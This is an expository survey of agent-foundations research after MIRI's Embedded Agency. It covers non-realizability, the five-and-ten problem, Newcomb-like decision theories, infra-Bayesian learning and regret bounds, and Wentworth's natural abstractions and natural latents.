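# After Embedded Agency: infra-Bayesianism, natural abstractions and Demski's later work

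## Which problems did Embedded Agency leave for later work?

Embedded agency is the problem of how an agent can reason and choose well when it is part of the world it reasons about. Standard theories of rational choice set this problem aside by treating the agent as separate from its environment, with observations coming in and actions going out, so the agent never has to model its own workings. But people, animals and computers are embedded agents. Each is part of the environment it models and acts on, and is smaller than that environment.

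Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wrote the standard account of embedded agency as a series of illustrated posts. The first appeared on 29 October 2018 and the full text on 15 November, according to the *Embedded Agency* topic page on LessWrong, the forum where much of the later discussion took place. The series informally surveys obstacles but solves very little, and later researchers have mostly used it as a list of open problems.

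The paper version of *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) begins with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no controller, her choice of action is a fact about that world, and the world is too big for her to store even one accurate model of it.

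AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, is already a good theory of agents like Alexei. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. It gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so simpler environments count for more. It then drops the programs that contradict its observations and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. But no computer program can compute AIXI, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if a world contains two such agents, the true environment of each is not among those it considers.

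Demski and Garrabrant sort Emmy's difficulties into four areas: decision theory (how to choose), embedded world-models (how to model a world bigger than oneself), robust delegation (how to build a trustworthy successor) and subsystem alignment (how to keep one's parts from working against the whole). Later work by Vanessa Kosoy, John Wentworth and Demski mostly concerns the first two.

### When no hypothesis is true

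A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses, gives each a prior probability, and shifts probability toward those that predict its observations well. Many theorems about such agents assume realizability, which means that the true environment is among these hypotheses. An embedded agent like Emmy cannot count on that. Thomas Larsen's *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* (2022) gives the usual reason, which is that a complete model of the world would include a model of the agent, which would include that same model, and so on without end. A commenter under the post objected that a program can contain a compressed description of itself. That seems right, but a small agent still has fewer possible states than its environment, so it cannot have a separate model for every way the environment could be.

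One guarantee holds even under non-realizability. If hypothesis h has prior weight π(h) and gives probability h(e) to a sequence of observations e, then the agent's own probability for e is at least π(h) · h(e), because it is a weighted average over all the agent's hypotheses. Taking logarithms shows that the agent's total prediction loss exceeds that of h by at most −log π(h). MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, the web version of that part of the series, also states this bound. If h has a weight of 1/1000, the agent's loss over the whole future is at most about 10 bits greater than that of h, where one bit is the loss from giving probability 1/2 to something that then happens.

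This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the bound compares the agent only with its own hypotheses. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with a fair coin in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Suppose the agent considers only two hypotheses, "heads 1/3" and "heads 2/3", and starts with even odds. Heads is twice as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, so every head doubles the odds on "heads 2/3" and every tail halves them. The log-odds, in bits, are therefore the number of heads minus the number of tails.

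For a fair coin, the number of heads minus the number of tails is a random walk, and with probability one it reaches every positive and negative value infinitely often. So the agent becomes 99.9% sure of one false hypothesis, later 99.9% sure of the other, and never stops switching. Its overconfidence gets worse with more data. After a million tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by several hundred, and a difference of 500 means odds of 2^500 to 1.

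The loss bound still holds. Each hypothesis began with weight 1/2, so the agent never falls more than one bit behind either. But compared with someone who knows that the coin is fair, it loses about 0.085 bits per toss in the long run. It also overpays for bets. When heads lead by three, the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of the heads-biased hypothesis, and the agent puts the probability of heads at about 63%. It will then pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, although the ticket is worth only 50 cents. When tails lead by three, it buys the opposite ticket at the same price.

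The endless swinging depends on 1/3 and 2/3 being equally far from the truth. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) recounts early results by Berk showing that, for independent observations and under fairly strong restrictions, a Bayesian's beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth. If "heads 3/5" replaced "heads 2/3", the agent would settle on 3/5, which is still wrong.

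An agent that acts has less reason to expect even this, because its beliefs influence its data. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies agents that pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by their current beliefs, and act as if it were true. In the paper's "self-defeating" regime, their beliefs never converge to a point.

Ordinary statistics has the same trouble in a milder form. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) simulated regressions in which standard Bayesian inference performed excellently when the model was right and "dismally" when it was wrong. Adding more complex models to the wrong set made it slower to recover. A variant that learns more slowly from each observation did well in both cases. The authors describe their wrong-model test as "evilly chosen", so it shows that such failures can happen, not that they are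 typical.

Demski and Garrabrant note that all existing optimality results for AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, assume realizability. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried the most direct repair, a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions by the same rules it uses to predict its observations. They proved that its predictor can fail in a world where each reward copies the agent's last action, if an adversary picks the actions. It is unknown whether the agent would ever pick such actions itself. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they sum to one lets it learn any deterministic computable environment.

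Wyeth and Hutter prefer another repair, which uses reflective oracles. These are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the device, and answer at random where a definite answer would create a paradox. An AIXI with such an oracle has agents like itself among its hypotheses. It still needs unlimited computing power, which no embedded agent has.

Limited computing power creates a further kind of non-realizability. An agent might know the exact laws of its world but be unable to work out what follows from them. It then needs to assign probabilities to logical statements. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable distribution can agree with all the consequences of a rich enough theory, so the agent's prior over mathematics contains no correct hypothesis. If the agent updates on each theorem it proves, its beliefs again swing back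 and forth.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, is an early answer. It assigns probabilities to logical statements so that no efficiently computable trader can exploit those probabilities without limit. The stricter classical standard rules out every Dutch book, which is a set of bets that the agent would accept individually but that together guarantee it a loss. Only an agent that knows all the consequences of its beliefs can meet that standard.

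### Tables, atoms and goals

A small agent cannot keep track of atoms. It has to think in terms of larger objects, such as tables and chairs, and use a finer description only where the coarse one fails. Every thinking creature arguably solves this problem constantly, but Demski and Garrabrant give it only a few paragraphs and no mathematics.

Embedded Agency describes an agent that has several models of the same world at different levels of accuracy, and whose limited computing power forces it to use the rougher ones most of the time. The agent needs a way to decide when to switch models and a way to translate between them, even though they don't match. For example, a table is a solid object in one model and mostly empty space in another. Such a contradiction may be harmless, because the coarse model is only meant as an approximation, or it may mean that one of the models needs revision.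 Standard probability theory gives poor guidance on how to tell which.

The problem is more serious when an agent's goal depends on a concept that its new model lacks. For example, an agent whose goal is to protect tables might adopt a better physics in which the word "table" does not occur. Peter de Blanc named this an ontological crisis in 2011. People seem to get through such crises easily, and they kept caring about their friends when physicists revised the theory of matter. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because everything humans value exists only in high-level models, so a change in the lowest-level model does not affect it. They do not explain what should happen to values when the high-level concepts themselves change.

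### The five-and-ten problem

An agent chooses by comparing what would follow from each action. Alexei can do this because his game is a function from button presses to results. Emmy will take only one action, and if she knows herself well enough, she may be able to prove which. To consider the other action, she must then suppose something she can prove false. This is a logical counterfactual, a supposition about what would follow if a logically settled fact, such as the output of one's own program, were different.

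In the standard example, an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first seeing how an agent could get this wrong, and constructs an agent that does.

Demski and Garrabrant's version consists of two short programs, a universe and an agent. The universe pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent has the source code of both programs and searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes the 5 it gets x, and if it takes the 10 it gets y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

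With enough time to search, the agent always takes the 5, even though the setup looks safe. The proof relies on the rule in logic that "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. It also uses Löb's theorem, published in 1955, which says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", this is □(□P → P) → □P. In this proof, P is the sentence "if the agent takes the 5 it gets $5, and if it takes the 10 it gets $0".

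1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. A long enough search then finds the proof. Here x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent takes the 5.
3. The universe pays $5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent does not take the 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can follow this reasoning, since it has both programs in front of it.
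6. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

The agent takes the $5 because it can prove that taking the $10 would get it nothing, and it can prove that because it takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though every step is valid and further thought does not help the agent.

In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, Fallenstein traces the problem to the comparison between options. An agent that needs only a proof that its own action reaches some goal is immune, because it does take that action, which makes the "if" part of the proven statement true. The problem returns when an agent compares a new option with a fallback.

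Using probabilities does not remove the difficulty. The probability of an outcome given an action that the agent is certain not to take is 0/0, which is undefined. Allowing a small chance of hardware failure makes the probability defined but not sensible. For example, an agent that always turns left may conclude that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, expect disaster, and keep turning left for no good reason. Occasional random actions show the agent what its alternatives lead to, but only when it acts unpredictably. A would-be security guard might get away with one random theft, but an interviewer who can read character will not hire a guard who steals as a matter of policy.

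Demski and Garrabrant agree that people take the $10 without any trouble, and say that this is what needs explaining. They do not expect future machines to take the $5. Making the agent ignore its own source code avoids the spurious proof, but Emmy would then no longer reason about herself as part of her world.

### Newcomb's problem

The environment may also contain something that predicts or copies the agent, and a decision problem with this feature is called Newcomblike. In Newcomb's problem itself, the agent can take either a big box alone or both the big box and a small box that holds $1. A reliable predictor has already put $10 in the big box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The usual version, as in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem*, uses $1,000 and $1 million, but the problem is essentially the same.

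| | Predictor expected "big box only" | Predictor expected "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the big box only | $10 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $11 | $1 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an action by what it would cause. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes, and taking both brings a dollar more whatever the big box contains, so a CDT agent takes both. Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an action by what to expect given that the agent takes it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an EDT agent expects $9.90 from taking only the big box and $1.10 from taking both, so it takes only the big box. With these payoffs, it would make the same choice for any accuracy above 55%.

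*What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009) credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with observing that two accepted principles, expected utility and dominance, conflict in Newcomb's paradox. Dominance is the rule that one should pick an option that is better whatever others do. Nozick found in 1969 that people divide almost evenly over the problem, and that many on each side think the other side silly.

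EDT wins more money in this problem, but it fails in others. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* describes a blackmailer who can predict the victim and sends a letter only if the victim's house has no termites and the victim will pay, or the house has termites and the victim won't pay. An EDT agent who gets the letter pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites, even though it has no effect on whether there are any.

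Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal chances and may show it to Bob. Bob, who reasons well about Alice, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that any card she hides is high, so she loses $1 half the time, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time, so a UDT agent never shows its card.

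UDT also does well in Newcomb's problem, but it requires the earlier self to foresee every situation that could arise. An embedded agent keeps thinking of possibilities that its earlier self never considered, so even the most promising decision theory in the series still faces the problem of non-realizability.

Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesianism starts from that problem. Its hypotheses are sets of probability distributions (credal sets), and it treats Newcomblike problems with the same mathematics. Wentworth took up high-level models and looks for natural latents, variables that could explain why different agents arrive at the same concepts. Demski has kept working on logical counterfactuals, in posts such as "Troll Bridge" (2019), and on the question of what a world-model is.

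## How does infra-Bayesianism let an agent learn when none of its hypotheses is true?

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making in which a hypothesis may describe only part of the world. If an embedded agent finds a true description of some aspect of its environment, it can use that description without having to describe the rest.

Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) traces infra-Bayesianism to Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, so the theory did not begin as a reply to Embedded Agency. The agenda is a research programme that aims, among other things, to prove how an AI will behave over time in an unknown environment. Kosoy had also worked on incomplete models, which constrain some features of a data source and leave others unspecified. For pure forecasting, she had a method that takes a countable list of incomplete models and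 makes predictions that come to agree with any model on the list that is true.

In 2020 Appel, who writes as Diffractor, tried to turn her scattered posts on the subject into one short post. The details didn't work, and Kosoy then found a more general theory that did. They published it that August, beginning with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. The introduction now recommends Gelb's expositions instead, because its own notation is obsolete.

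Infra-Bayesianism and Embedded Agency both address non-realizability, but infra-Bayesianism approaches it from learning theory. Kosoy points out that the problem would remain even if the agent were separate from its environment, since an environment can be too complex for the agent to compute.

### Hypotheses that leave things out

Suppose an agent watches an endless sequence of bits and notices that every other bit is 0. A Bayesian hypothesis must also give probabilities for the remaining bits, and it is false if those are wrong. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions, which here contains every distribution under which every other bit is 0. In some of these distributions the remaining bits are random, and in others an opponent chooses them to hurt the agent. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which distribution is true, meaning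 that it assigns no probabilities to the distributions.

The agent chooses by maximin, taking the policy with the highest worst-case expected value. If C is the credal set and U is the agent's utility, it picks the policy π that maximizes the minimum of E[U | μ, π] over all μ in C. When offered even odds on any bit, it bets on 0 at the predictable positions. It declines to bet at the other positions because, for either bet, the set contains a distribution under which the bet loses. Diffractor and Vanessa call the imaginary force that picks the worst case "Murphy".

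Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) illustrates credal sets with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 balls in an unknown mix. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a chosen urn has a chosen color. People usually value bets on red and black equally within each urn, but value bets on the second urn less. No single probability explains this, because a Bayesian's prices for red and black from the same urn must add up to $100. But if an agent's credal set for the second urn allows any chance of red between 40% and 60%, the agent values each bet on that urn at $40.

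Credal sets are much older than infra-Bayesianism. In the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy says they come from imprecise probability theory, which mostly decision theorists and economists have used. Kosoy and Appel's contribution is to combine them with the theory of agents that learn by acting.

A betting game in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows why this could help an agent that faces a better predictor. Omega has two yes-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. It asks Bob one question, and Bob can bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Bob is a Bayesian who thinks he has an even chance on whichever question he gets, so he expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega can predict both the answers and Bob's bets, and it asks a question Bob will get wrong whenever there is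 one. Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per round on average.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that includes every way Omega might select the question. Any bet then has a negative worst case, so she refuses to play and loses nothing. Bob could also avoid losing by believing that the right answer depends on what he bets, but that would be an odd belief about cause and effect.

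### Remembering what did not happen

A learning agent must revise its credal set after each observation. Diffractor and Vanessa use a coin example to show that the obvious method, updating every distribution in the set separately by Bayes' rule, goes wrong.

The agent sees a fair coin land, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments. COPY pays 1 if the agent's word matches the coin and 0 if it doesn't. REVERSE HEADS pays 0.5 when the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says. When the coin lands heads, it pays 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads". These are the expected rewards of the four possible policies:

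| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite of the coin | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Before the toss, the agent should plan to always say "tails". If the coin then lands heads, Bayes' rule doesn't favor either environment, because both gave heads a probability of 1/2. Saying "heads" would give a reward of 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" would give 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 for both words, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

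The remedy is to keep the value that the agent expected from the branch that did not happen. The agent would have said "tails" on tails. That branch had a probability of 1/2, so it contributed 0.5 to the expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding these amounts back gives:

- "heads": 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so the worst case is 0.25
- "tails": 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so the worst case is 0.5

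The agent again prefers "tails", as it did before the toss. This agreement between earlier plans and later choices is dynamic consistency.

An infradistribution includes the extra bookkeeping in the hypothesis. In the simplest case, it is a set of pairs (m, b), where m is a measure, like a probability distribution except that its total weight need not be 1, and b is a number. Each pair gives a payoff function f the value m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum of the payoffs weighted by m. The infradistribution gives f the lowest of these values. When the agent observes an event, it cuts m down to the outcomes still possible and adds the expected payoff from the excluded outcomes to b. It then shifts and rescales the values so that a guaranteed payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 is worth 1. In the coin example, this means subtracting 0.25 and doubling, which makes "tails" worth 0.5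 and "heads" worth 0. If there is only one pair and it starts as an ordinary probability distribution, this procedure is Bayes' rule.

One drawback of this consistency is that an infra-Bayesian's b depends on its utility function and on what it would have done in the other branch, whereas a Bayesian can update without knowing what it wants. Some readers also doubt that what would have happened on tails should affect what the agent says on heads, an objection that applies to updateless decision theory too.

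The four policies in the table are all deterministic. If the agent could randomize, it could guarantee 0.625 by always saying "tails" on tails and saying "tails" with probability 3/4 on heads. Diffractor and Vanessa exclude such policies because randomizing requires random bits that the rest of the environment can neither read nor influence. An embedded agent may have a random number generator, but the theory treats it as part of the environment, where it might be biased or insecure.

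### The Nirvana trick

Newcomb's problem does not fit easily into a set of environments, because an ordinary environment responds to the agent's actions, while the predictor responds to the agent's policy. The Nirvana trick gets around this by changing the rewards. The agent considers two environments, each with a fixed prediction. If its action ever contradicts the prediction, it receives an infinite reward, called "Nirvana".

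| | Prediction: "big box only" | Prediction: "both boxes" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the big box only | $10 | infinite | $10 |
| Agent takes both boxes | infinite | $1 | $1 |

The agent takes only the big box. In the payoff table, an infinite reward replaces the usual $11 for fooling the predictor, and this reward never affects the worst case. The agent therefore behaves as if the predictor could not be wrong.

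With an infinite reward, the trick works only for deterministic policies. A randomizing agent would have some chance of contradicting either prediction, so its expected reward would be infinite in both environments. Diffractor and Vanessa also describe a version in which Nirvana gives a reward of 1 in every later round. This version fits learning theory better but covers fewer decision problems. Appel later wrote that the trick began as a "weird hack that happens to work" and now followed directly from a more elegant form of the mathematics.

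### How fast can the agent learn?

A learning agent has many hypotheses and doesn't know which of them hold. Kosoy studies this with multi-armed bandits, a standard model in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees the outcome. Each hypothesis assigns each arm a credal set of distributions over outcomes. In every round, the environment may use any distribution from the true hypothesis's set for the chosen arm, and that distribution may depend on everything that has happened so far.

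Regret measures what the agent loses by having to learn. If V is the best worst-case reward per round available to someone who knows the true hypothesis, the agent's regret over N rounds is N · V minus its expected total reward. For a class of hypotheses with a linear structure, Kosoy gives an algorithm whose regret grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors. A hundred times as many rounds therefore bring only about ten times as much regret, so the average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

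In one of Kosoy's examples, an algorithm sets the traffic lights in a small city. The residents of one neighborhood make a fixed average number of leisure trips but split them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema, and may even change their minds because of the lights. The algorithm can learn the total number of trips and choose settings that keep waiting times low for the worst split. Standard bandit methods don't apply, because they need either a stable distribution for each setting or rewards that vary regularly with the settings.

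This result still requires a weaker form of realizability. At least one hypothesis must be true in everything it claims about the city, though it can leave the rest of the city undescribed. The credal sets must also be defined by linear equations on expected outcomes. If a hypothesis gives only a lower bound on an arm's average reward, the regret is often much worse.

The benchmark is also lower than usual. Most work on adversarial environments compares the agent with the best fixed action in hindsight, while Kosoy compares it with what it could have guaranteed in advance. One reason to accept the lower benchmark, given in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), is that in some environments with several steps per episode, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

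Their paper extends the theory from bandits to a broad class of repeated decisions. The learner makes its forecasts with a simulated prediction market, an idea partly drawn from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts stray from it. Another bettor profits if the forecasts are too optimistic about rewards. The market sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. No bettor can gain more than that total, so the forecasts cannot stay badly wrong.

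For linear bandits, this improves the 2024 bound from quadratic to linear in the number of dimensions. For episodes with H steps, S states and A actions, the regret over T episodes is at most about H√(S³AT), assuming that the rewards in an episode are suitably bounded. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). With rewards on the same scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only after about S⁷A episodes, which is 20 million for ten states and two actions.

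Neither bound guarantees that the agent can do its calculations in a reasonable time, which matters as much as regret for embedded agents. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found the first case with such a guarantee. When the arms and outcomes form balls in ordinary space and the rewards and constraints are linear, a polynomial-time algorithm keeps regret near √T over T rounds, and no algorithm can do substantially better. But several small generalizations of the problem are NP-hard, so they almost certainly have no efficient solution.

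### Experiments against classical agents

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. The agent handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no lasting state. With a single ordinary mixture of hypotheses, its results exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

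The main experiment used two arms, the first giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. In a "safe" world, these were the only rewards. In a "risky" world, the first arm also had a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about which kind of world it was in, while the Bayesian agents started with a definite probability for each kind. The table shows the results for agents that always chose the action they currently rated highest.

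| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Initial probability of "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times that of the Bayesian. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls, which means that in a typical run the agent hardly ever pulled the better arm.

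The Bayesian's failure also depended on a rather extreme prior. The regret figures imply that each pull of a trapped arm lost 9.6 on average, while the same arm gained 0.4 in a safe world. A Bayesian who knew which arm gave more reward would therefore avoid it if the prior probability of a risky world were above 4%, so an even prior would have been enough.

In another test, the agent knew only that one arm paid off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other between 0.4 and 0.8. It always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average payoff of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

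The agent also solved Newcomb's problem, taking only the big box whenever the predictor was accurate enough to make that the better choice. But the researchers had told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It succeeded because it evaluated whole policies, with the prediction depending on the policy, and not because of Knightian uncertainty.

### Is maximin too pessimistic?

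An agent that always prepared for the worst case would seem useless. In the worst case, a person will have a stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody should plan their day around that.

Kosoy answers that the agent is pessimistic only about what it cannot learn. It assumes the worst within each hypothesis but has an ordinary prior over the hypotheses themselves. One hypothesis can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis holds and plan accordingly. Hypotheses under which the agent is doomed whatever it does don't affect its choices, because they change the value of every action by the same amount.

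The learning algorithms support this answer. Kosoy and Pathak's learner starts with a narrow, optimistic view of what the environment can do and widens it only when the outcomes require it. It then picks the arm with the best worst case under that view. Appel and Kosoy show that a learner with low regret on every hypothesis will do at least about as well as the most favorable true hypothesis guarantees. The agent therefore benefits if the environment is more favorable than its vaguest description suggests and a more precise hypothesis captures this.

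The agent in the two-arm experiment had no such protection, because its uncertainty about whether the world was safe or risky was Knightian from the start. It avoided the better arm, and it could never learn which kind of world it was in by pulling the worse one. So how pessimistic an infra-Bayesian agent is depends on which uncertainties its designers treat as learnable, and the theory gives them little help in deciding.

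Even a learnable hypothesis gives the agent only a guaranteed minimum. David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a companion to his "mostly critical" review of February 2023, compares the guarantees the two theories give in general environments. One worry is that an agent that has done better than its guarantee through luck could touch a hot stove and still meet the guarantee. Kosoy replied that any agent with a rich enough prior has to keep exploring, since touching the stove might always turn out to have some benefit, and that an agent with a perfect model would never be pleasantly surprised. This is a fair point about exploration, but it doesn't explain why good luck should make an agent more willing to touch the stove.

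Exploration also assumes that there are no traps, meaning mistakes the agent can never recover from, but the real world has plenty of them. Kosoy considers it clear that an agent can learn when there are no traps, but accepts that the conditions for learnability need more work. The theory is also hard for outsiders to check. Matolcsi's review reported that, according to Kosoy, only three people fully understood the 2020 sequence.

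### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

The hypotheses described so far are about the agent's own actions and observations. A physical theory isn't written from the agent's viewpoint, so an agent that believes one must still work out where it is in the world. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later extension, uses hypotheses about the physical world and about which computations that world runs. The agent locates itself by checking whether its own program is among those computations, and its goals are also about computations. But the mathematics requires a monotonicity principle, under which running an additional computation can never make the world worse by the agent's standards. If suffering consists of certain computations, the agent cannot want less of it. Few people would accept this as a description of their own values, and in 2025 Marcus Ogren proposed a non-monotonic version.

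## Which concepts would different agents share, and which agent designs does selection favour?

John Wentworth argues in a 2019 post, *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, that most of the problems in Embedded Agency come down to how to abstract, which means throwing away information about a system while keeping enough to predict what matters. An abstraction still answers some questions reliably. A street map of New York leaves out potholes and water mains, but it shows how far Times Square is from the Met.

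The post applies this idea to each area of the sequence. An embedded agent's world-model is smaller than the world, so it has to be an abstraction. To make decisions, the agent must use the model to work out what would happen under different actions, which requires finding its own computations in the model. An agent that improves itself needs to translate its goals from the old model to the new one. And to keep its parts aligned, it has to recognize other model-makers in the world, including any inside itself.

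A map can also change what it describes. If a traffic app sends every driver down the emptiest road, that road fills up, so the app may do better by randomizing its advice. Wentworth expected a theory of ordinary abstraction to show how to handle such cases. A commenter replied that self-reference may change what kind of thing a belief has to be, and that ignoring it at first allows many tempting simplifications. The later mathematics doesn't settle this disagreement, because its agents are outside the system they model.

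### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's project plan, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), splits the hypothesis into three claims:

- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system.
- **Human compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
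- **Convergence:** a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

The first two claims are empirical. The third, convergence, is more mathematical, because one could hope to prove which learners will find which summaries in which environments. A gear illustrates all three claims. It contains a huge number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do, and anyone who studies gearboxes is likely to notice this.

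The way people learn words is some evidence for shared concepts. A one-megabyte image has 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images, and a learner with no idea what "dog" might mean would need roughly that many labeled examples. People usually need one to five. The introductory post *Natural Latents* concludes that they must have nearly all of the concept before they hear the word. But people also have similar brains, so this is only weak evidence that other kinds of mind would share their concepts.

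Wentworth's Telephone Theorem, from 2021, treats an abstraction as information that stays relevant far away. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. In a game of telephone, each player hears only the player before, so the mutual information between the original message and what a player hears can never rise along the line. It can't fall below zero either, so it must level off. In the limit, each player perfectly passes on whatever information survives.

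### Natural latents

Wentworth's later work uses natural latents, which don't require any notion of distance. A latent variable is one that an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. It is natural over two or more parts of a system if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once the latent's value is fixed, the parts are independent of each other.
- **Redundancy:** each part is enough, by itself, to work out the latent's value.

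Suppose an artist draws random green and purple lines and sends a friend a copy of only the green lines. The friend then adds new purple lines. The green lines are a natural latent over the two pictures. Say the green lines contain 10 random bits, which both pictures share, and the purple lines in each picture contain 5 private bits.

| Candidate latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 shared bits | Yes, since only unrelated private bits remain | Yes, since both pictures contain them |
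| The 10 shared bits and the artist's 5 private bits | Yes | No, since the friend's picture reveals nothing about the artist's private bits |
| Only 3 of the shared bits | No, since the other 7 still match | Yes |

A natural latent contains everything the parts have in common and nothing else. Some systems have no natural latent. For example, three flips of a coin with an unknown bias are independent given the bias, but one flip isn't enough to work out the bias. With 1,000 flips, each half gives a good estimate of the bias, so the bias is approximately a natural latent over the two halves.

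The concept of a dog needs the same treatment. A single dog may have three legs, so each part has to be a random set of dogs large enough to give a good idea of what dogs are generally like. The full summary would include the typical dog genome, which is about 1.2 gigabytes of information that most people know nothing about. It is an open question why people find it useful to organize their thinking around a summary they don't know.

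### Translating between two agents

If a variable L makes two parts independent, it must determine any variable R that one can recover from each part alone. Call the parts X₁ and X₂, so that R = f(X₁) = g(X₂) for some functions f and g. For variables with discrete values, the proof is short:

1. Fix the value of L. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent too.
2. Let p be the probability that R has some value r. The probability that f(X₁) and g(X₂) both equal r is p, because they are always equal. It is also p², because they are independent.
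3. The equation p = p² holds only if p is 0 or 1. So once L is fixed, R has only one possible value, which means that R is a function of L.

In the example, any variable that makes the two pictures independent must therefore contain all 10 shared bits.

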